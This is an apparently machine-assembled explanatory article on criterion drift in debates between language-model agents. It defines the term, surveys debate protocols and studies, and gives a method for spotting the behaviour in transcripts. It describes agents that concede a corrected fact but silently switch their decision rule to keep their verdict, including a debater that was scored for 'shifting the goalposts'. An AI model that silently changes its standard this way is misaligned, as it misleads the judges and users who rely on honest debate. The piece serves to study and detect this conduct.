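# Criterion drift in debates between language-model agents

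## What criterion drift is, and how language models debate

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents either answer a question, read each other's arguments and answer again, or argue before a judge. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation, and the agents in one debate may all be copies of the same model. Developers use debate to get better answers than one model gives alone, and safety researchers have proposed it as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. Criterion drift is a change during a debate in the criterion, the rule for reaching a verdict from the facts. It is a problem when an agent concedes that it had a fact wrong, then changes the rule and keeps the same verdict.

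Suppose a team has two agents debate whether to adopt a software library. The team's rule is to adopt it if its median response time is at most 200 ms and reject it otherwise. Agent A argues for rejecting it, claiming that the median is 240 ms. Agent B shows that the correct figure is 180 ms, and A accepts the correction. A then argues for rejecting it again, because the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms.

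The library now passes the team's rule, which concerns the median. A's second argument could still be entirely true, since the 900 ms figure may be accurate and slow requests are a real reason to dislike a library.

### The definition in symbols

A verdict V is the result of applying a criterion C to the facts F, or V = C(F). A criterion has up to four parts: what it measures, a threshold, weights (if it combines several measures) and a scope (the cases it covers). The team's criterion measures median response time, has a threshold of 200 ms and needs no weights because it uses only one measure.

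At the start, the facts F include a median of 240 ms, and C(F) = reject. After B's correction the facts are F′, with a median of 180 ms, and C(F′) = adopt. A has accepted F′ but still holds its verdict V, reject, which C no longer supports. It can update its verdict to adopt. It can contradict itself by accepting the 180 ms and keeping the median rule but still answering reject. Or it can adopt a new criterion C′ for which C′(F′) = V, so that "reject" again follows from the facts, and only this third response is criterion drift.

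The condition C′(F′) = V is very easy to satisfy. For any facts and any verdict, some rule connects them, even if it is only "reject, whatever the figures are". So A's verdict following from its new criterion is no evidence that the criterion is a good one. In the example, A has not fully stated the criterion. It calls 900 ms too slow without naming a limit, so B cannot tell whether 500 ms or 300 ms would have been acceptable.

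Drift is silent when the agent doesn't say that it has changed its criterion. "The library is still too slow, since the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms" is silent drift, and the word "still" suggests that A has applied the same standard all along. A could have written that the library passes the median rule, but that the median is the wrong measure for this service and the team should add a limit on the slowest requests. A would still be changing the criterion after a concession, but everyone could see the change and argue about it.

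A might be right about the measure. If loading one web page sets off 100 independent requests, the chance that at least one of them is among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most page loads would then include a wait of around 900 ms or longer, and a team that looked only at the median would miss it. "Drift" means only that the agent changed its criterion from C to C′, whether or not C′ is better.

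An agent can sometimes concede a point and consistently keep its position. If B had corrected the figure to 210 ms, A could have accepted the correction and still rejected the library under the same rule. This affects how to interpret the little evidence there is on what agents do after they concede. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tracked the options that debating agents chose from one turn to the next. Agents switched in only 4.1% to 5.2% of comparisons, depending on whether the debaters were the same model, from the same family of models or from different families. When an agent strongly agreed with a peer's pushback, it switched every time in the same-model and same-family debates, but in only 55.0% of cases in the mixed-family ones. When its agreement was more qualified, the mixed-family figure fell to 17.5%.

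In mixed groups, many agents concede the point but keep their chosen option. Some may have changed their criterion. Others may have contradicted themselves or conceded something that made no difference under their existing criterion. The labels record only agreement and choice of option, so they cannot be used to calculate the proportion that drifted.

### Agents who revise their answers and then decide together

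Debate between language models takes two main forms. In one of them nobody has a side to defend. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, use a typical version, with three agents:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasons.
2. Each agent then receives the question again, together with its own previous response and those of the others, and writes an updated answer.
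3. The agents repeat the revision for a fixed number of rounds (two, in these experiments).
4. The program takes the majority of the final answers as the answer of the group.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines agent i's response in round t as o(i,t) = D(q; O(i,t−1)), where q is the question, O(i,t−1) is the set of responses from the previous round that the agent can see, and D is the debate protocol. In this formula, a criterion from outside the debate must be part of q, which is the same in every round. Any other criterion exists only in the agents' responses, which they write anew each round. Wynn and colleagues prompted each agent to treat the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer, without naming a criterion.

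This does little harm on their test questions, because those come with an answer key. The criterion for a school arithmetic problem is correctness, and no agent's argument can change the key. Evaluative questions have no such key. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), five agents have 20 rounds to choose among three ways of financing universal health coverage under a fiscal cap: a single public payer, a public option alongside private plans, or tightly regulated competing insurers. The cap does not settle how much a patient's choice of insurer should count against cost, so the agents must supply their own weights. After each turn the program records an agent's preferences over the three options, its confidence and some tags. This record shows a shift in preference as a number, but a shift in the weights behind it would have to be found by reading the free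 text.

Memory and speaking order matter as well. In the debates of Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, agents could look back over at most two turns of messages, to keep the prompts short. A standard that an agent stated only in its opening message would then be out of view before a five-turn debate was over. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares synchronous debates, where all agents answer at once, with round-robin debates, where they speak in turn. A standard introduced by the first speaker in a round-robin can reach the last speaker within the same round. In a synchronous debate it has to wait for the next one. (That is an inference from the two procedures. The paper's subject is how agents revise verdicts and conform to each other.)

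Kaesberg and colleagues tested seven rules for how the group reaches a decision, changing only the rule. They gave three agents expert roles suited to the task. Under the consensus rules, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends once enough of them do. Under the voting rules, the agents vote after the third turn, and a tie leads to another round. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions, and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

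| Rule | How an answer wins | MMLU-Pro (%) | MuSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | One vote per agent, most votes wins | 32.0 | 55.2 |
| Ranked voting | Agents rank the answers, best overall rank wins | 33.1 | 52.5 |
| Cumulative voting | Each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers | 28.3 | 56.8 |
| Approval voting | Each agent approves as many answers as it likes | 29.2 | 50.9 |
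| Majority consensus | More than 50% agree | 36.4 | 27.8 |
| Supermajority consensus | More than 66% agree | 35.2 | 29.3 |
| Unanimity consensus | All agree | 36.3 | 28.2 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks and voting suits reasoning tasks, with average gains of 2.8% and 13.2%. Voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR and 13.1 on a reading-comprehension set, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) uses stricter rules in a simulated jury of twelve. The jurors vote every twelve turns and must be unanimous, and the debate ends in a hung jury after three votes in a row without a change.

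None of these rules is a criterion in the sense used above. A majority rule sets how many agents must say "reject", but not what should lead an agent to say it. Three agents could reject the library, one over its median response time, one over its slowest requests and one over its licence, and the program would count a unanimous verdict. This form of debate usually has no rule about who may change the criterion. The operator can rewrite the question before a run. During the run, no agent has the authority to change the criterion, but any of them can do so in its next message.

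Whether debate improves answers depends on which models take part. Wynn and colleagues compared the majority answer before and after debate in ten groups drawn from three small models. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell in all ten groups. In the group with one agent from each model, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.4% on that test but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on a general knowledge test and from 86.8% to 90.2% on school arithmetic. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports more favourable results with newer small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Across four studies, deliberation improved on aggregation alone, provided the models came from different families.

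Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their mathematical model, agents that merely absorb each other's answers do not, on average, become more confident in the correct one. The gain has to come from each agent's own judgement of the arguments it has read, which they call private critique. They also show why agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. If N agents give answers with correlation ρ, their vote carries about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is fewer than two for five agents and a correlation of 0.5. All these results concern the correctness of answers, and none measures whether the agents kept to one standard during the debate.

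### Agents who argue for a side before a judge

In the other form, the agents have opposing roles and a separate judge decides. Quanta Magazine describes an early demonstration, from before language models were good enough to debate in words. Two models were given the same picture of the digit 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, which acted as judge. The criterion was beyond dispute, since both sides' claims were judged by which digit the picture showed.

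In debates between language models, the operator usually assigns each debater a position. The debaters make opening statements, then answer each other for one or more rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a side. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has an affirmative debater who speaks first, a negative debater who corrects the affirmative's mistakes, and a judge who decides whether a correct solution has emerged and whom to support. Some versions don't require the debaters to disagree. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a proposer defends its answer while an independent critic decides whether to agree. The paper compares this setup with "consultancy", where the judge hears only the proposer.

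The criterion can enter this form of debate through the question, the debaters' speeches and the judge's instructions. The criterion in the judge's instructions decides the outcome. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) is unusually explicit about this criterion. Its adjudicator writes no arguments, holds no position and cannot see the debaters' personas. It scores the challenger and the defender between 0 and 1 on logic and on ethics. Its settings include weights for logic and ethics, which add up to 1, and a decision threshold.

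Changing these weights can change who wins, as an invented example shows. Suppose the challenger scores 0.7 on logic and 0.3 on ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the higher weighted total wins. With weights of 0.8 on logic and 0.2 on ethics, the challenger wins by 0.62 to 0.58. With equal weights, the defender wins by 0.70 to 0.50, although the facts and scores are the same. The weights are therefore part of the criterion, and it matters that in this design the adjudicator holds them and debaters cannot edit them.

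Most judges get looser instructions. If the team tells its judge only to decide which agent argued better, then A's remark about the slowest requests amounts to a proposal to replace the median rule, and the judge may accept the proposal without noticing it. Formally, only the judge can set the standard, but a judge with no written criterion has to find one somewhere, and the debaters' speeches are the most readily available source.

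The debater's position also differs, because an agent told to argue for rejection cannot change its answer to "adopt" without abandoning its role. Once B has corrected the figure, a new criterion is almost the only coherent argument A has left.

Debate systems do use written criteria, though sometimes to rate the debaters rather than their answers. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* includes a prompt that asks a model to draft two or three criteria for judging which candidate would make the best affirmative debater. A system could apply those criteria perfectly and still not state the standard for judging answers to the question.

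### Where the terms come from

The terms "criterion drift", "pinned criterion" and "drift flag", in the senses used here, do not appear to come from any study of debating agents, so they are best treated as working labels. A pinned criterion is written down before the debate, shown to every participant and changed only by a stated procedure. A drift flag is a labelled notice in the transcript showing which part of the criterion changed, where, and from what to what.

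"Criterion drift" has older meanings in other fields. In the study of perception, an observer's decision criterion is how strong a signal must be before the observer reports it. *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (2022) simulates an observer whose criterion wanders at random over thousands of trials, whereas in a debate the criterion changes in a way that preserves the agent's verdict. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), on systems that keep learning as new data arrive, uses the term in a closer sense. It defines criterion drift as a change in the learning criterion that results from the algorithm's own choices while the data stay the same. In a debate, the agent first concedes a point about the facts, and then its criterion changes. Criterion drift in debates also differs from "criteria drift",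 in which human graders revise their standards as they read more outputs, and "problem drift", in which a debate gradually departs from its assigned task.

Most research on debate evaluates the outcome of the interaction, while a smaller body of work examines the arguments themselves, according to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026). Studies that look inside a debate tend to look for changed answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,040 questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed. Each agent answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their full reasoning. Of the 5,200 pairs of agent and question, 3,277 were stable when the agent reconsidered alone. More than a third of the answers were therefore unstable without peer influence, so a changed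 answer is not necessarily a sign of conformity. Counting flips also misses cases where an agent changes its criterion but keeps its verdict.

The closest direct measurement of changing criteria comes from negotiation. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate over repeated episodes, each time naming three or four criteria for judging whom to trust and giving each a weight. From one episode to the next, an average of 26.8% to 35.4% of the weight moved to different categories. Agents that name their own standards evidently change them, but these agents had new experience to respond to in each episode and no verdict to defend against a correction. The study does not record concessions, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, which does, leaves out criteria. How often a debating agent does what A did with the library remains unmeasured.

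## How to recognise a changed criterion in a transcript

Criterion drift appears in a transcript as a concession followed by a verdict that the earlier rule no longer supports. Debaters seldom state their rules in full, so the reader has to write them out, in five steps.

1. Mark the concession. Find the message in which the agent accepts a factual correction, and note the corrected fact.
2. Write out the criterion in force before that message: what it measures, its threshold, any weights and its scope. Take it from the question or the operator's instructions if they state one, and otherwise from the agent's own earlier messages.
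3. Apply that criterion to the corrected facts. If it still gives the agent's verdict, the agent had no need of a new one and the reading can stop. If it doesn't, write out the criterion that the later verdict requires.
4. Compare the two criteria part by part and name the part that differs.
5. Check whether the agent announced the change. An announcement mentions the old rule as well as the new one. "What really matters is battery life" doesn't, because a newcomer could not tell from it that the agent had argued from price until then.

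These steps follow from the definition of drift, and no study appears to have tested them on debate transcripts. The second step takes the most judgement. When nobody has stated a rule, a reader can sometimes infer one. For example, an agent that has compared purchase prices for two rounds has been treating price as the measure. The reader should mark that entry as inferred. If the messages don't support even an inference, the reader should enter "unknown", and the case can't count as drift even if it looks suspicious. In the third step, a reader can easily invent a foolish rule and attribute it to the agent, since some rule will always connect the facts to the verdict. It is fairer to write the rule closest to the old one that the agent's words allow, and to leave blank whatever the agent left open.

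The agents' instructions affect what a concession means. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt forbids each debater to concede or abandon its assigned statement, so an unchanged verdict reveals little, though a reader can still record any change in the criterion. The cooperative prompt in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* tells agents to "concede points readily" when the other side has merit, while the adversarial one permits agreement only after an agent has tried hard to refute the point. "You're right about the price" is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance under the cooperative prompt than under the adversarial one. A reader can check whether the agent goes on to use the corrected fact. If it accepts a new price but two messages later calls the product expensive based on the old one, it has not really conceded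 the point.

### Six kinds of change

In each row below, an agent accepts a fact that should have reversed its verdict, but keeps the verdict by introducing a new rule. All the examples are invented.

| Kind of change | Verdict the agent keeps | Rule before | Fact it accepts | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another quantity | Don't approve the drug | It must lower blood pressure | It does | It must lengthen life |
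| Stricter threshold | Don't buy the laptop | The battery must last 8 hours | It lasts 9 | It must last 10 |
| New weights | Choose option B | Cost counts for more than speed | Option A is cheaper than the agent claimed | Speed counts for more than cost |
| Redefined term | The firm can't bid as a local firm | "Local" means having an office in the city | It has one | "Local" means having its headquarters there |
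| Another scope or comparison group | The school is doing badly | Compare it with all schools | It is above the national average | Compare it with schools in rich districts |
| Heavier burden of proof | Don't fund the tutoring scheme | One sound trial must show a benefit | One has | Two independent trials must show it |

The thresholds rise here because all but one of the agents are resisting something. An agent defending a purchase would lower them and ask for less proof.

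A heavier burden of proof resembles the stricter battery threshold in the laptop case, but it applies to the evidence. The tutoring scheme can therefore be as effective as the old rule required and still fail the new one. Redefinition is the hardest of the six to spot. The rule "only local firms may bid" reads the same after "local" is redefined, so a search for altered wording finds nothing, and the reader has to compare the cases to which the agent applied the word. One change can also fall under two headings. Redefining "fast" to refer to a computer's start-up time instead of its processor also changes the quantity, and a reader should record both.

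When an agent introduces new weights, the reader needs to check their effect with arithmetic. Suppose a team scores two options out of ten, with higher scores better, and weights cost at 0.6 and speed at 0.4. Option B scores 5 on cost and 8 on speed. An agent defending B claims that option A scores 7 on cost and 4 on speed, which would put B ahead by 6.2 to 5.8. The other agent then shows that A's cost score should be 9, and the defender of B accepts the correction.

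| | Cost | Speed | Cost 0.6, speed 0.4 | Cost 0.4, speed 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, corrected | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Option B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

Under the team's weights A now wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If the agent reverses the weights, B wins again, by 6.8 to 6.0.

Agents rarely state weights as numbers, but a reader can work out which weights would lead to their verdict. If the weight on cost is w and the weight on speed is 1 − w, option A totals 9w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 5w, and option B totals 5w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 3w. The two are equal when w is 0.5. An agent that accepts the corrected scores and still prefers B must be giving cost less than half the weight. If it said earlier that cost mattered most, its weights have changed.

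If the agent had said only that both things mattered, the same calculation would show that it need not have changed its criterion. B wins for any w below two-thirds on the uncorrected scores, and for any w below a half on the corrected ones. An agent that gave cost a weight of 0.4 from the beginning would therefore have chosen B both times. Its verdict would be consistent with its own weights, though still wrong under the team's.

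### Why a lost fact leads to an argument about words

Greek and Roman teachers of rhetoric had a method, now called stasis theory, for finding the point at issue in a dispute. In *De Inventione*, Cicero lists four things the parties may disagree about: what happened (fact), what to call it (definition), whether it was just or useful (quality), and whether this is the proper case before the proper people (jurisdiction). He says the dispute is about definition when the parties agree on what happened but not on what to call it. In his example, a man steals a sacred vessel from a private place. Everyone agrees that he stole it, but they disagree about whether he committed sacrilege or only theft.

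Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation) ranks a defendant's options in a similar order. The strongest defence is to deny the charge, followed by denying the particular act alleged, then justifying the act, and, as a last resort, raising a point of law. A defendant who admits the fact can't use the strongest defence and must choose a weaker one. In Quintilian's example, a man has stolen private money from a temple. The accuser defines sacrilege as stealing anything from a sacred place. The accused admits to ordinary theft but replies that sacrilege is stealing something sacred.

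A debating agent that has conceded a figure is in much the same position. It can't go on contesting the fact, but it can say that the figure doesn't amount to what the rule names (definition), that something else matters more (quality), or that the rule doesn't apply to this case (jurisdiction). Each of these replies can carry a changed criterion. The parallel is an inference from courtrooms, since nobody seems to have measured how debating agents respond after a concession. Charney (2022), in *Stasis*, works through the theft of a bicycle and points out that the accused neighbour can anticipate the stages and prepare an answer to each. Someone reading a transcript can anticipate them too, and look first for a word whose meaning has narrowed or widened since the concession.

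The temple thief's argument is not criterion drift. He disputes the meaning of "sacrilege" in the law, and nothing in the case suggests that he ever used the word differently. It would be drift if he had argued earlier that stealing anything from a temple was sacrilege.

Quintilian also describes how to attack a definition, and one of his examples provides a good test for a debater's new rule. Some young men put up a mock tomb for a friend who has missed their dinner. The friend's father lands on the shore, reads the name and hangs himself. Their accuser says that anyone whose act leads to a death is its cause. The young men answer that this definition would also convict the accuser, witnesses and judges in every capital case. Similarly, if the agent's new ten-hour rule would also exclude the laptop that the agent recommends, the agent doesn't hold the rule, or at least isn't applying it.

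Complaints about speakers who leave the question at issue are as old as the term for that question, "stasis". Quintilian, discussing the term's origin, reports that Aeschines, prosecuting in Athens, asked the jury to hold Demosthenes to the stasis of the case.

### Real disagreements about a standard

A reader looking for shifting words may mistake a real dispute about meaning for evasion. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) calls such disputes metalinguistic negotiations, in which speakers disagree, usually tacitly, about how best to use a word. For example, two cooks taste the same chili, and one says that it is spicy while the other says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be speaking truly by his or her own threshold for "spicy". They still disagree about which threshold to use, and the answer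 will decide whether anyone adds more spice.

Two people may know exactly what waterboarding involves and still disagree about whether it is torture, because they define torture differently. One follows the United Nations in counting any severe suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain on the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. In choosing a definition, they are choosing how to treat prisoners. Such a dispute is real even if the speakers have an ulterior motive. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy, and their argument is still about the merits of Subarus.

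Some arguments over what a word means can be settled by a fact. Suppose everyone at a party can see how tall a guest is, and someone says "he's tall" to show a visitor what counts as tall locally. If somebody objects, local usage determines who is right. A debate with a written criterion is often similar, because agents who disagree about "fast" can look up the operator's definition. If nobody defined the word, there may be no fact that settles their argument.

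A reader can tell an evasion from an open question about a standard mostly by checking whether the agent has applied the disputed word consistently. Plunkett and Sundell infer from each speaker's consistent use of a word that the two speakers mean different things by it. In their example, two people argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, and one always counts animals as athletes while the other never does. A drifting agent instead applies the word one way before the concession and another way after it. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, people can disagree with their past selves, and a drifting agent does so while writing as if it had held one view throughout.

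Some philosophers dispute Plunkett and Sundell's analysis. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. According to *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, speakers convey claims about how to use a word only when they know that they are using it in different senses. If this second objection is right, an agent that silently changes what "local" means has not even proposed a new standard, because its opponent doesn't know that the meaning has changed. Even if Plunkett and Sundell are right that a tacit proposal is still a proposal, the opponent may well miss it. Either way, a reader should not credit an agent with arguing for a standard that it merely began to use.

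### A published exchange, coded

Opper, a company that runs a gateway to AI models, publishes debates in which several commercial models vote on a question. *About the AI Roundtable* explains that the models get one round of revision if their first answers disagree, and that another model then writes a summary. In the debate *Are AI skeptics constantly moving the goalposts*, six models voted four to two that sceptics constantly move the goalposts to dismiss the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like competence.

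All six discuss the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Much of their disagreement is about the word "constantly".

| Model | Vote | What it grants | What its vote takes the claim to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | The AI effect is real, and some sceptics do move the goalposts | Sceptics as a group do it |
| Sonar Pro | No | Some sceptics update their criteria | All sceptics do it |
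| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Not all scepticism is goalpost-moving | It happens persistently, though not in every sceptic |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | Not every critic does it | It recurs each decade, as machines pass new tests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Refining a benchmark can be legitimate | It is a lasting hallmark of scepticism |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes | Legitimate concerns exist | It is a pervasive pattern in the debate |

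The five steps apply to GPT-5.4's statement as follows. First, GPT-5.4 concedes that the AI effect is real. Second, its criterion before the concession is unknown, because Opper's page gives only the final statements. Third, its "no" requires the claim to be true of sceptics in general. Fourth, this rule can't be compared with an earlier one, because no earlier one is known. GPT-5.4 does well on the fifth step, because it opens by saying that its answer depends on the word "constantly". The right entry is an open dispute over a standard, with no finding of drift.

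Claude Opus 4.6 replies to that argument that "constantly" doesn't mean "universally", and that persistent recurrence is enough. This is a good reply, because GPT-5.4 had read a word about how often something happens as a word about how many people do it. Sonar Pro had appealed to principled critics within the field, and Claude narrows the scope by answering that researchers at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who assess particular architectures are not the "AI skeptics" of the question. The question's wording supports this exclusion, since it refers to dismissing the possibility of AGI. The models largely agree about the facts and disagree about what to call them, a distinction Cicero drew. The question doesn't define the term, so the vote count partly reflects how many models read "constantly" loosely.

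The summary can't replace the statements because it leaves out the adverb. It reports a majority ruling that sceptics "do indeed move the goalposts", but GPT-5.4 had already agreed that some sceptics do this.

The question in a companion debate, Opper's *Are AI skeptics, particularly in the LLM era, moving the goalposts*, includes the condition "without any substantial reason". All six models ended at "no", including the four that had voted "yes" in the "constantly" debate. The person who wrote the question had set a more demanding standard, so the difference in votes isn't drift. Grok began at "yes" and said that it was changing its vote, which is an ordinary update. Kimi K2.5, however, seems to have changed a factual claim. In the "constantly" debate it described embodiment as one of the new, untestable requirements that sceptics introduce, but in this one it called grounded physical understanding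 a longstanding requirement. The debates were separate sessions and the wording isn't identical, but a reader who compared only criteria would miss this difference.

A few exchanges picked for their subject can show how to code a transcript, but not how often agents change their criteria.

### Hard cases

Clarifying a vague criterion after a concession looks like drift because the wording changes. A vague criterion decides some cases and leaves others open. A clarification keeps all of those decisions and settles some of the open cases, so one reversed decision is enough to show that the criterion has changed. Suppose an agent asks for "good battery life", accepts that a laptop lasts nine hours, and then says that "good" means at least ten. If it earlier praised another laptop for lasting eight and a half hours, it has changed its criterion. If it never applied the phrase to anything, nine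 hours was an open case and the explanation is consistent with what it said before. In that case, a threshold just above the conceded figure is suspicious but doesn't prove a change, and the accurate label is "clarification after a concession".

The models use this defence on behalf of the sceptics. In the companion debate, Claude Opus 4.6 argues that AGI never had a crisp definition, so there were no fixed goalposts to move. Kimi K2.5 also denies that the goalposts moved, but claims that AGI has always meant flexible competence across domains. They can't both be right, because Claude's argument implies that the sceptics clarified a vague term, while Kimi's implies that they kept to a settled one.

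The test is harder to apply when a criterion is worded broadly enough to cover later additions. In Opper's *When two AIs disagree, what should ultimately determine which answer deserves support?*, all six models said that they had kept their original position, though several took in criteria proposed by the others. GPT-5.4 had asked for evidence, reasoning and successful validation "against the question's goals". When others pressed for safety, it replied that validation must cover safety if the task includes it. This is a clarification, because the original wording allows for it. Claude Opus 4.6 said that it wanted to incorporate performance against the actual objective, which its first answer had underemphasised, and that this only enriched its position. That is closer to an addition. Neither is the kind of drift studied here, because no model had conceded a fact that counted against its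 position. It would be useful to ask either model which answer it would support when the old and new criteria conflict. Grok 4.1 Fast addressed this by saying that ethics should guide how people apply an answer but should not decide whether it is true. Opper's page nonetheless lists all six models as agreeing that adherence to human safety must help resolve disagreements between AIs.

Adding a forgotten requirement always changes the agent's stated criterion, because some option that passed the old rule will fail the longer one. An agent might accept the nine-hour figure and say, "I should have mentioned that the laptop also has to run Linux." The reader should check whether the requirement appeared earlier. If it was in the operator's brief, it applied all along, and the agent is returning to the criterion in the brief. If the agent had already rejected another laptop for not running Linux,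 its claim that it forgot to state the requirement is believable. If neither is the case, the requirement is an announced addition, and whether the team should accept it depends on the rules for amending a criterion.

An agent that falls back on a second reason it held from the start need not have changed its criterion. One case can rest on several grounds. In the *Institutio Oratoria*, an accused man may deny one fact, justify another and raise a technical objection to a third. If an agent's opening message rejected the laptop for its battery and for its lack of a repair service, the agent can lose the argument about the battery and still reject the laptop for the second reason. The reader has to check that the second reason was enough by itself. If the agent called the missing repair service "a minor drawback" in its opening and treats it as decisive after conceding the point about the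 battery, it has changed how much weight it gives that reason, even though it gave both reasons from the beginning.

Having held a reason from early on counts in an agent's favour only if the agent was free to choose its own standard. If agent A had complained about the library's slowest requests in its first message, its argument would still have fallen outside the team's rule.

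## Why debating agents change the criterion

Several things could explain why agent A accepted that the library's median response time was 180 ms and then rejected the library for its slowest requests. The operator may have told A to argue for rejection. A may have been sticking to the first verdict it gave, or finding reasons for a verdict it had already reached. It may have accepted B's figure mainly to sound agreeable. And if the debate question states no rule for deciding, an agent has to choose its own standard and can easily switch to another.

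These causes can work together, and no study seems to have separated them. Most of the evidence is about conditions that would make drift more likely, but some shows a model changing its standard to suit a verdict.

### Agreeing with a peer and keeping the answer

Drift requires an agent that concedes without changing its position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* gives some idea of how common such agents are. In it, committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, none of which has a correct answer. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. On each turn, an agent wrote a reply to its peer, labeled how far it agreed with the peer's message, gave its current choice among the survey's options, and stated its position in a paragraph. Its peer saw only the reply.

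In the two-member debates between models from different families, agents agreed with a peer's pushback on 60 of the sampled turns, strongly on 20 and with reservations on 40. They kept their option on 42 of those 60 turns. Between models of the same family, agents that agreed with reservations kept their option nearly half the time.

Drift could have happened in those 42 turns, but the agents labelled their own replies and the labels are rough. When an outside model read the mixed-family replies that the agents had labelled as qualified agreement, it gave only 59.2% of them the same label. An agent can also accept an objection to one of its reasons and still have enough support for its answer. In one exchange, both agents completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Inkling had called education a fundamental human right. GPT-5.6 Terra objected that this overstated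 the case for university, and that university doesn't suit everyone. Inkling largely accepted both points, kept its answer, and described its stance as "fortified rather than weakened". It needed no new criterion because its opening had also said that education is equally important for everyone regardless of gender, which was enough to support its answer.

The paper came close to counting drift. A model compared each agent's position paragraphs before and after a turn and labeled them unchanged, changed in conclusion, or "adjusted", meaning that the main conclusion stayed the same but its reasons, scope or qualifications changed. Criterion drift would fall under "adjusted", but so would many harmless changes, such as dropping a weak argument. The paper reports only how often the conclusion changed, so it establishes a condition for drift but not how often drift occurs.

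### An assigned side to defend

A debater assigned a side cannot change its position when corrected, so it can only change its arguments. An experiment in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* suggests that models can readily supply new ones. In 300 cases from the mixed-family debates, the experimenter returned to a chosen turn and privately told the agent due to speak that it must oppose its peer's main conclusion. In the original conversations, 52.3% of the replies at those turns strongly agreed with the peer. With the instruction, every reply disagreed, so the models could evidently produce objections on demand to views they would otherwise have endorsed. The experiment measured how much the replies disagreed, not what standard they used, so it shows only that assigning a side generates arguments.

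*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* covers questions where a better argument can in principle defeat any position. Its agents receive a philosophical outlook to reason from instead of a conclusion to defend. An Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated whether free will exists, in ten five-round debates for each of three adjudicator settings. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, played every part.

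When the adjudicator scored logic alone, the Supernaturalist tended to lose its claims in the same order. It lost claims about a non-physical soul first, because nobody could test them, and then claims about moral responsibility, because of counterexamples. Its claims about what it feels like to deliberate gradually weakened in later rounds. The agent then rebuilt its thesis on new, mostly empirical grounds. In one exchange it defended free will by citing research that treats a brain signal preceding movement as random fluctuation rather than the start of a decision. By the last round, according to the paper, its position was "philosophically unrecognizable".

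This is a striking case of an agent keeping its thesis after losing its original reasons, but it is weak evidence of drift. An agent can find new evidence for a thesis without changing its rule for what counts as evidence. The Supernaturalist also moved towards the adjudicator's standard, which asked for empirical support, whereas a drifting agent moves away from a standard it has failed. The paper treats the growth in the Supernaturalist's evidence, from 2 items to an average of 8.7, as a sign of the change and calls it the largest relative expansion in any setting. Its own table contradicts that ranking, since the evidence grew to 11.2 items when the adjudicator weighted logic and ethics equally and to 10.0 when it scored ethics alone.

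The program also rewards agents for replacing lost arguments. The paper gives the score for each thesis as S = s̄ × n/(n + 1), where s̄ is the average strength of the agent's surviving claims and n is the number of them. In an invented example, an agent has three claims with a strength of 0.7 each, so S is 0.525. A successful challenge cuts one claim to 0.1, and S falls to 0.375. If the agent withdraws that claim and adds two new ones with a strength of 0.6 each, S recovers to 0.52. Before each revision, the program shows the agent how much it would gain by strengthening its claims, adding another or withdrawing the weakest. An agent that replaces damaged claims with new ones is therefore doing what the program suggests, and might not do so without it.

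One exchange in these debates comes closer to drift. The Supernaturalist had claimed that the existence of moral responsibility implies free will. The Empiricist replied that people regularly hold each other legally and morally responsible while accepting that their actions are determined. The Supernaturalist didn't dispute this, but answered that its claim concerned only responsibility in the sense of ultimately deserving blame, a restriction it had not stated before. The adjudicator called the reply "shifting the goalposts" and scored the Empiricist's logic at 0.9 and the Supernaturalist's at 0.4.

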